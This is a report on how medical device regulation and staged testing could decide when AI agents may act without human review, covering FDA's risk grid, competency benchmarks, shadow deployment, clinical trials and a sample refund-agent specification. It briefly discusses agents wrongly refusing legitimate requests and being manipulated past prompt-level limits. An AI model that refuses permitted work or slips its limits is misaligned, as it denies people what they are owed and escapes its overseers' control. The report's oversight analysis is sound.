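# Staged Real-World Validation Before Granting Autonomy to AI Agents

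## How medical devices are authorised and why changing software is a problem

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, often using tools such as databases, browsers or ordering systems. An organisation that adopts one usually starts by having a person approve each action before it takes effect. If the agent does well, the organisation may give it more autonomy by letting it take more actions without approval. Medical device regulators have long made similar decisions. They allow products into use before anyone knows everything about them, monitor how they perform, and decide what should happen when a maker changes one.

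Suppose a clinic uses an agent to handle repeat-prescription requests. The agent reads the patient's message, looks up the record, checks for drug interactions and overdue blood tests, and drafts an order, which a pharmacist approves or corrects. After 400 requests, the pharmacist has found nothing seriously wrong, and the clinic has to decide whether the pharmacist can stop checking. If it decides yes, and a month later the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it with a newer one, does the decision still hold?

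Device law offers much guidance on both questions, but legislators and regulators wrote most of it for products that stay the same after sale.

### Authorisation for an intended use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Broadly, the law defines a device as any instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An agent that recommends an insulin dose to a patient probably meets this definition, but one that only books rooms for a hospital probably doesn't, because Congress excluded certain software for administrative support.

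FDA authorises a product for an intended use, not a technology in general. The intended use specifies the product's purpose, users, patients and setting. This matters for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are now built on. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, gives the example of one foundation model used in two products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and another that chats about the image and the pathology report. A reviewer with evidence that the model finds tumours well would still know little about whether it explains them well.

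The FDA sorts devices into Classes I, II and III, with stricter controls as risk rises. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. Most others take one of three routes.

The most common route is premarket notification, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

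De Novo classification is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. FDA judges the device on the evidence submitted for it, and if the agency grants the request, later makers can use the device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies, and cannot rely on its similarity to an earlier product.

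In the European Union, makers of most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Makers can then apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the European Economic Area.

Nearly all AI devices authorised in the United States have gone through the 510(k) route. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 entries on FDA's public list with decisions from 1995 through 2025. Of these, 1,376 went through 510(k), 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,094, or about 77%. The list had grown to 1,614 entries after the update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide.

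These totals only approximate the number of AI products. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and warns that it is not comprehensive. Each entry is also an authorisation, and a sufficiently important update needs a new one, so Lee and Youn counted a product again whenever its maker obtained a separate authorisation for an updated version.

### Locked, retrained and continuously learning software

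Premarket evidence is most useful when patients get the same product that the maker tested. How closely AI software meets this condition depends on how the software changes.

Locked software keeps the same parameters, the numbers set during training, until the maker releases a new version. Some makers periodically retrain their software on fresh data, test the new version and release it as a replacement. The software in use is still locked, but the original test results apply to an earlier version. Continuously learning software, which FDA also calls "unlocked", adjusts its parameters during use. It has no stable version to test, and two hospitals that install the same product may be running different software a few months later.

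As of November 2024, every AI device the FDA had authorised was locked, including those that makers replace with retrained versions. Federal rules require a new 510(k) when a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker can avoid some of these applications with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it may later make on its own. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device.

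Locking gives less assurance for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, than for an ordinary image classifier. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently even when every parameter is fixed. Locking the software also does not stop its surroundings from changing. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts to serve an older population, performance may drift, meaning it changes over time because the cases, the users or the system have changed.

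*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that under FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative product's performance may drift without one. Nothing then prompts the maker to test again. This gap is why postmarket evidence, gathered after a product goes on sale, is becoming more important.

The gap is wider when the manufacturer does not own the model. Under FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software, a manufacturer who buys a component "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device. That arrangement is harder to sustain with a foundation model than with, say, an operating system, because the model may produce the medical content itself. The manufacturer may be unable to find out how the supplier trained the model or on what data, and the supplier decides whether the model stays locked.

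FDA returned to the problem in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, FDA's position is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whichever model it uses. FDA also asked what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. A manufacturer that does not know about an update cannot retest its device in response.

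### Why agents fit the system badly

A typical authorised AI device takes one kind of input, most often a medical image, and produces one kind of result. Its maker can collect a few thousand images, have specialists label them, and measure how often the software agrees with the labels. An agent that takes free text can receive a much wider range of inputs. In its 2024 briefing, FDA concluded that "it is unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and noted that a slight rewording of a request can change the response. Testers can still draw a sample of requests, but they have to argue that the sample resembles what patients will write.

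An error in a generative tool's output can also take the product outside its intended use and into a function that no regulator considered. FDA's example is a tool that summarises a patient's visit. If it inserts a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, it is diagnosing rather than summarising, which is a different function with a different level of risk. An image classifier that errs, by contrast, is still performing the task it was built for.

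The number of steps also matters, because a high score on single steps does not establish a high score on whole tasks. The prescription agent, for example, might check drug interactions flawlessly after opening the wrong patient's record. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent and never caught, it finishes a 20-step task without error about 82 times in 100. This figure is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and real errors are often correlated.

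An agent's tools can change independently of its model. *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, an announcement by the Dresden research centre EKFZ for Digital Health of a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article by Oscar Freyer and colleagues, describes agents as databases and computational tools controlled by a language model, which makes the decisions, handles errors and determines when the task is complete. If the operator of a drug database reorganises it, an agent that uses it may behave differently even though the model is the same.

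Freyer and colleagues argue that US and European rules suit static, narrow products under human oversight, and that meaningful use of autonomous agents in healthcare will probably remain impossible in the medium term without substantial reform. FDA has not gone that far. According to Covington, FDA's August 2026 paper contains no separate framework for agents, and FDA asks in it whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. The products authorised so far are narrow, which is compatible with either view.

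### Where generative AI devices stand in late 2026

In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none was a generative AI device. But FDA had cleared a diabetes app called UpDoc in December 2025, and the law firm Steptoe reported that the app's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

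The two statements may be consistent. In its 2024 briefing, FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, so FDA may regard the model as part of the interface. UpDoc's clearance supports this reading. FDA had warned that a generative device would likely raise different safety questions from a non-generative predicate, even with the same intended use, and a device that raises different questions cannot be cleared through 510(k) by comparison with that predicate. UpDoc was cleared through 510(k) by comparison with an older insulin product, without a clinical study. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app refers to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language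 model. This explanation is an inference, since the spokesperson did not explain the count.

A conventional device can also contain a foundation model. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported the clearance of a program that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays, a familiar task for authorised AI. Software that drafts the radiologist's report is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received FDA's breakthrough designation, which brings faster and closer dealings with the agency but does not permit sale (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

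Generative AI reaches patients and clinicians in products that FDA does not review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most such tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. The count of zero authorised generative devices is therefore a poor guide to how widely medicine uses the technology.

Firm rules are some way off. FDA describes its August paper as material for discussion, not draft guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, noting that FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later.

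### The four parts of validated status

Authorisation applies to a product and its intended use, so whether an agent has been tested enough depends on its configuration and what it will be used for. Validated status is a finding that one deployed configuration of an agent may do a stated task in a stated setting with a stated degree of autonomy. A regulator can make this finding, and so can a hospital or company deciding how to use its own software.

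The deployed configuration is the whole system as used, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, data sources and safeguards. Two products with the same model but different prompts are therefore different configurations. FDA already considers more than the model. Its 2024 briefing lists built-in prompts and "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, among the design details for generative devices.

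The task has to be narrow enough to test. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, FDA (2025) found the app substantially equivalent for its stated indications for use, which cover adults with type 2 diabetes. The clearance does not extend to patients with type 1 diabetes, although they also take insulin. Similarly, results from 400 repeat prescriptions are not evidence about new ones, where the agent would have to judge whether the drug suits the patient at all.

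The setting is the place, the patients and the people around the agent. If a second clinic keeps less complete records, or serves more patients who write in another language, the first clinic's results may not predict how well the agent will perform there.

The finding should include the degree of autonomy because the risk of an output depends on who sees it before it takes effect. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reported that a European certificate of September 2026 lets breast-screening software from the company Vara report normal exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. A certificate that only let the same software suggest "normal" to a radiologist would have granted much less autonomy.

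The clinic's 400 requests are evidence of how the old model handled repeat prescriptions in that clinic while a pharmacist approved every order. Ending the review increases the agent's autonomy. Errors that the pharmacist would have corrected now reach the patient, and the clinic loses its routine way of noticing them. Switching to the supplier's new model changes the configuration, even if staff see the same screen. Much of the old evidence may still apply after either change, but the clinic needs a reason to think so.

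## Stating what an agent may do and with how much supervision

Nobody can judge whether the clinic's record of 400 repeat prescriptions is sufficient evidence until someone writes down what the agent may do and with how much supervision. Suppose the clinic wants the agent to renew blood pressure tablets without approval for patients who have had a blood test in the past year. If only 60 of the 400 requests fit that description, the clinic has 60 relevant cases, and it needs to know how many of those drafts the pharmacist corrected. Excluding patients with kidney disease would change the count again.

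Lenz makes a related objection to FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. A device maker should derive its acceptance criteria, the results a product must achieve in testing, from written design requirements. FDA's paper covers many ways of testing generative devices, but not how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. In Lenz's view, that question arguably comes before any discussion of risk or testing.

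### What the claim must contain

Medical device makers already write a claim of this kind when they state a device's intended use. In Britain, this statement is called the "intended purpose" and also covers how the device's outputs should influence decisions, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on a meeting it held in February 2026.

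An agent also takes actions, so its claim needs to list them. Permitted actions need limits, such as a maximum dose or payment, because an agent can often use the same tool for both small and large actions. The claim should also list excluded actions. An agent with access to a prescribing system may be able to cancel prescriptions as well as renew them, and if the claim lists only renewals, testers may never try a cancellation.

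The claim must also specify who reviews what, and when. A pharmacist who approves an order before it goes out can prevent harm, which isn't possible when reviewing a sample of last week's orders. Review may also decrease in steps, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Agler adds that a Class II device may need premarket approval, the most demanding route, if its maker increases its autonomy.

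### FDA's two-axis framework

In the August paper, FDA sketched a way to compare such claims by risk. One axis is what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions along it:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
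- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision. Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, reports more of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, as does advising on a change in basal (long-acting) insulin, although the software only gives information in both cases. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment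 for a stroke. Software that acts is therefore not always riskier than software that advises.

Lenz compares the two axes with ISO 14971, a standard under which makers assess the probability and severity of harm. As human oversight decreases, a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But the activity axis reflects only how easily an error gets through, not how often the software makes one. Two insulin apps could occupy the same point on the grid even if one were wrong ten times as often. That is acceptable if the grid is used to set how much evidence a maker must produce, since the evidence then measures the error rate. But neither axis accounts for the number of people exposed, and participants in the MHRA workshop noted that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk when a product is widely used.

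FDA published the framework as part of a request for comment, which closed on October 19, 2026, so the framework is not policy. FDA did not address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches in the paper. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a function's place on the grid does not determine whether it is a device, which class it belongs to, or what evidence its maker must submit. FDA has suggested that evidence could scale with risk, but Covington points out that it has not described the scrutiny it would expect in each region of the grid.

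### Objections and hard cases

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but argues that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if categories are divided so sharply that a small difference in how someone characterises a device leads to a much larger regulatory burden, companies will design devices to avoid the stricter category rather than to address the risk.

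This is likely to happen at the line between non-directive and action-directing information. FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The Chamber agrees about the disclaimer but says makers also need to know what would make an output less directive.

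Conversations are harder still, because they move along the axis. A patient might ask what a normal fasting glucose level is, then mention this morning's reading, then ask whether tonight's insulin dose is too low. Each answer may be a small step from the last, but the exchange has moved from general information to dosing advice. A tester who scored each answer without the earlier messages could miss this. FDA is considering assessing risk over realistic conversations instead. The limit in a claim therefore has to apply to the most directive answer the software can give in a conversation, not to its typical answer.

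A second difficulty is that some users cannot check the output they receive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to existing US law, which does not class some decision-support software as a medical device, partly because a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A patient often cannot do this, and a generalist may be less able to than a specialist. FDA is therefore asking whether patient-facing functions carry more risk. It raises the same concern about measurements, since a doctor may have no independent way to notice that a machine's number is wrong.

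The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It would judge risk by how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because an app that tells a patient to change tonight's dose would also rank as high risk under the Chamber's test, since nobody qualified reviews the advice before the patient injects.

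### Two devices with narrow claims

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, screens retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route. MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* describes it as "strictly autonomous", meaning that no specialist has to interpret the image.

The claim is narrow in almost every other respect. FDA authorised the software to detect one condition, "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, in adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, from images taken with one model of camera. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software gives a result only if the images are good enough, and that result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. Specialists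 can settle whether each answer was right, so the maker could measure both wrong referrals and missed cases in a trial of 900 patients. The maker did not have to show that the software could recognise glaucoma, handle pictures from other cameras or choose a treatment.

UpDoc, the diabetes app that FDA cleared in December 2025, has a riskier task because it tells patients how much insulin to take. Its maker limited what it had to prove by leaving most of the medical judgement to a doctor. The doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The app's fixed algorithm then calculates each instruction from those settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes a patent for the system in which the language model collects glucose readings and medication logs and then speaks the algorithm's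 result.

According to FDA's published summary, UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. When a patient reports a symptom, the app follows the doctor's plan, or locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the plan does not cover that symptom. Each dose change is limited to 20% by default. Three 20% increases in a row would raise a dose by about 73%, but the doctor's maximum dose limits the total.

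This design leaves much less to test than a free-form insulin adviser would, because engineers can check a fixed formula against known answers. The remaining risk is mostly in the conversation. For example, the model could record a spoken reading of 118 as 180, and the formula would then calculate a dose from the wrong number. The FDA reported satisfactory software testing and studies in which patients and clinicians completed the critical tasks safely, but its decision summary gives no rate for errors of this kind.

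The FDA clearance also covers only the insulin function. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc presents its platform more broadly, as a way for clinicians to deploy AI agents for certain care-related tasks.

FDA designed its grid for generative devices and published it after authorising both products, but they are still useful for testing it. Adjusting basal insulin is one of FDA's examples of high-consequence advice, yet UpDoc needed no clinical study, because its maker could rely on an older product and a doctor sets the plan. IDx-DR is hard to place. It could count as autonomous action, since it reaches a diagnosis alone, or as action-directing information, since a doctor still makes the referral. The Chamber's complaint about inconsistent placement seems justified.

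### A specification for a refund agent

The same approach works outside medicine, where companies can borrow published scales of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
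3. Consultant: the agent leads but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still operate at Level 1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

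A single level for a whole agent is too coarse for a specification, because the same agent may need approval for a large payment but not for a small one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may carry it out. The hypothetical specification below makes the same distinction for an online retailer and gives each action its own level.

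| Part of the claim | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Handle refund requests for physical goods under the retailer's written returns policy |
| Users | Customers who have logged in and write in English; six trained support employees |
| Setting | US orders paid by card and delivered within the past 60 days |
| Small refunds | Pay up to $40 to the original card, without approval, if the warehouse has logged the return (Level 5) |
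| Medium refunds | Prepare refunds of $40.01 to $250; an employee approves each before payment (Level 4) |
| Large or disputed refunds | Gather records when an employee asks; the employee decides (Level 1) |
| Total limits | Without approval, no more than $80 per customer in 90 days and $2,000 per day overall |
| Excluded actions | Refusing a refund, paying to a different card, offering compensation, passing work to another agent |
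| Mandatory handover | Any mention of injury, fraud or legal action |
| Later review | Each week a supervisor checks 50 small refunds chosen at random |

In Feng and colleagues' framework, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which here would be the customer. Customers shouldn't approve their own refunds, so the levels in the table refer to the retailer's employees.

The total limits serve the same purpose as UpDoc's maximum dose. They prevent a customer from splitting a $240 claim into six requests of $40. They also let the retailer know before any testing that unreviewed refunds cannot cost it more than $2,000 a day, even if someone manipulates the agent. This holds only if the payment system enforces the limits, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in the agent's prompt.

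Refusals require an employee because an agent can wrongly refuse a request as well as wrongly approve one. An agent that refused every request would never make a wrongful payment, but it would deny customers money they were owed. FDA's paper describes a similar problem in medicine. A tool that sends too few patients to emergency care delays treatment, and one that sends too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care.

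Naming a reviewer does not guarantee a useful review. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping. Participants in the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking a system's notes because the notes have been accurate. To test for this, the retailer could occasionally insert a refund that breaks the policy and record whether the employee catches it.

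### When the task is too broad to specify

A refund agent is an easy case because the retailer has a written policy and a small set of actions. The MHRA workshop dealt with two products that were harder to define. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes clinical notes, and its maker registered it in the lowest risk class. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain customers' blood test results. For both products, participants tried to identify when the product would start doing something medically different, such as supporting a diagnosis.

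They found that whether advice counts as medical can depend on who receives it. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They were also unsure whether telling a user that they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, counts as a diagnosis. A maker's stated intention does not settle how an output should be classified, because a language model can produce outputs that its maker never intended.

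Workshop participants thought "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" would not suggest medical advice. The workshop report is not MHRA policy. FDA's approach, which considers what the output leads someone to do, whatever its wording, seems safer because a maker can easily train a model to say "may".

On enforcement, participants agreed that disclaimers are not enough and favoured technical guardrails, such as restricting a product to predefined uses. They also warned that if a regulated product refuses too many questions, patients may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has no such limits.

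This problem is worse for a general office assistant. The claim that it "helps employees with their work" does not define which cases count, so no number of successes can support it. A company can still write claims for particular functions, such as filing expense reports under $100, and keep the assistant at Level 1 for everything else. The assistant then has to recognise which requests belong to which function. It can also get this wrong, which is why FDA's proposed competency tests include staying within scope, with needless refusals counting as failures.

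## Testing an agent before it acts without review

A specification narrows what testers have to examine, but an agent that accepts free text can still receive more kinds of request than anyone could try. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper borrows an approach to this problem from medical education. Examiners test a trainee doctor on a range of abilities rather than on every case the doctor will meet, and senior colleagues then supervise the trainee's work with patients.

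The FDA calls its version of staged validation a competency-based approach. A maker would first benchmark the device, which Crowell & Moring compares to a board exam, and then move to "clinical confirmation", which the firm compares to supervised practice. The maker would test the whole deployed configuration. Wilson Sonsini thinks a foundation model's scores alone are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent.

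Lenz thinks the two parts essentially describe what engineers call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs). Lenz also thinks the methods are reasonable and have precedents with other devices. FDA would not expect every device to go through all of them.

### Benchmarks

In benchmarking, testers run the device on many prepared cases, with no patients involved. According to Innolitics, FDA proposes to measure ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculating doses and asking the right follow-up questions. Two concern consistency across repeated or reworded requests and across groups of patients. The last applies only to agents and covers planning within set limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping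 for a person before an irreversible action.

For the clinic's prescription agent, a tester could build a fictional patient record, make the drug-interaction database return an error, and see whether the agent reports the failure or drafts the order anyway. The tester should run each case several times. If the agent fails a case one time in ten, five independent runs have about a 41% chance of exposing the problem, compared with 10% for a single run.

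Free-text answers are slow to grade. FDA wants makers to set the scoring method and pass mark in advance, and to use expert graders who are independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The same independence would apply to a language model used as a grader. Innolitics, which sells testing services to device makers, favours having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those labels to train a model that grades the rest, which would save a lot of money. But if the grading model and the agent have the same error, such as an outdated dose limit, the grading model will mark it as correct, so people need to keep checking a sample of the grades.

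FDA also names three weaknesses of public benchmarks. A model may have seen the questions during training, scores may be so high that the test no longer separates good products from mediocre ones, and the cases may not resemble real patients. Independent organisations could reduce the risk that a model has already seen the questions by keeping test sets secret, which FDA is considering. No prepared test set can show how the device fits into a clinic's work or what users do with its answers.

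### Clinical confirmation

The FDA lists five ways to learn more about a device, from reviewing old cases, which exposes no patient to it, to running a clinical trial.

In a retrospective evaluation, testers give the agent real inputs from the past, such as last year's prescription requests, and compare its drafts with what the pharmacist did. Real requests contain misspellings, missing test results and contradictory notes that people who write test cases tend to leave out. But the records don't show what would have happened if the pharmacist had acted differently. If the agent asks about dizziness and the pharmacist never did, testers don't know what the patient would have said. If the agent refuses a renewal that the pharmacist approved, they don't know how the refusal would have affected the patient.

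Shadow deployment means running the agent on live cases and recording its outputs without using them in patient care. The clinic can count how often the agent's order matches the pharmacist's and have someone examine each mismatch. It can also find problems that don't appear in stored data, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late.

Shadow deployment cannot show how people respond to the agent's actions. Testers cannot learn whether patients would misread its messages or pharmacists would come to rely on its drafts, because neither group sees them. The test may also end early for an agent that works in several steps. For example, an agent might order a drug that the pharmacy has run out of. In ordinary use, the pharmacy would reply, and the agent would have to suggest a substitute or hand the case to a person. In a shadow test, the order never goes out, so the agent gets no reply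 unless the testers simulate one. Shadow results are therefore better evidence about an agent's first action than about later ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked FDA for examples of when this kind of evidence would be reliable enough to support a review.

Medical schools examine students using standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. Testers can use them to record whether an agent asks the right questions and how soon it recognises an emergency. However, a trained actor may describe symptoms better than an ordinary patient would. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models for help did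 so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Tests in which another model played the patient did not predict these failures. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. But some failures arose because people left out details or didn't follow good suggestions, and a better model may only partly make up for that.

Clinician adjudication is mainly a way of scoring, so testers can combine it with the other methods. Qualified clinicians review the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. This suits questions with several acceptable answers. FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A device could match the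 median clinician's overall error rate while making fewer small mistakes and a greater number of dangerous ones, so adjudicators need to record how serious each error is. They can only judge whether a decision looks right, so their scores don't show whether the patient recovered.

Whether an agent passes a test can depend on what it is compared with. FDA asks whether makers should sometimes compare a device with what patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care. A device that is worse than a specialist could pass that test. FDA also notes that measuring the clinician and the device as a team may be more appropriate. For the clinic, a good result for the pharmacist and agent together would be weak evidence of how well the agent performs alone.

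In a prospective study, investigators choose their measures in advance, enrol patients and follow them, sometimes choosing at random which patients get the device. This can show how the device affects patients' health if it has the same autonomy in the study as it will have later. Even a large study may miss rare harms, and it cannot establish how the device will work in very different clinics or after a major update. FDA says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case, and has asked for advice on sample sizes.

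### Three clinical studies and the autonomy they tested

A prospective study tested IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, before the FDA authorised it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist centre graded without seeing the software's results.

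The investigators had complete results for 819 people. Of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, the software identified 173, or about 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or about 90%. The targets were 85% and 82.5%.

The trial tested autonomous diagnosis, because no specialist looked at an image before the software gave its result, and the operators resembled those who would later use the product. But a correct referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient then sees the eye specialist, and the trial did not measure how many did.

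Hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, with much weaker evidence. The model alerted staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

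Epic's model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The study was retrospective and the model only advised, so the results show how accurate the scores were but don't cover autonomous action.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then found that the model did no better than chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians had recognised a possible case. It had apparently been picking up signs of the clinicians' suspicions, such as the tests and treatments they ordered. If a hospital had replaced those clinicians with the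 model, it would have removed the information that made the model look useful.

The Swedish mammography trial is much stronger evidence, though for a limited kind of autonomy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores.

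Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result supports the claim the investigators had set out to test, that AI screening was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it was better. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

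The software decided whether one or two radiologists would look at each image, so at least one always did. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader on most images. It did not test what would happen if software reported normal exams without a radiologist, which Vara's European certificate now allows.

### Licensing AI as doctors are licensed

None of these three products plans and carries out a series of actions, as an AI agent does. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article on healthcare agents, Oscar Freyer and colleagues raised the longer-term possibility of licensing agents through a system adapted from the one for doctors. An agent would go through structured training and gain autonomy only after performing safely and effectively.

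Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) made a fuller proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, a licensing authority would set a scope of practice for a developer's base model. The model would have to reach minimum scores within that scope, then complete a supervised period in an accredited clinical setting. It might then be retested regularly.

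In 2026, Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made the case for autonomous clinical AI in particular, meaning agents that make decisions about care with no clinician reviewing each case (Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). They link the proposal to the shortage of clinicians, which creates demand for such agents. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want regular assessments and supervised practice for generative tools, and argue that current device rules "are ill equipped" to evaluate them (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*).

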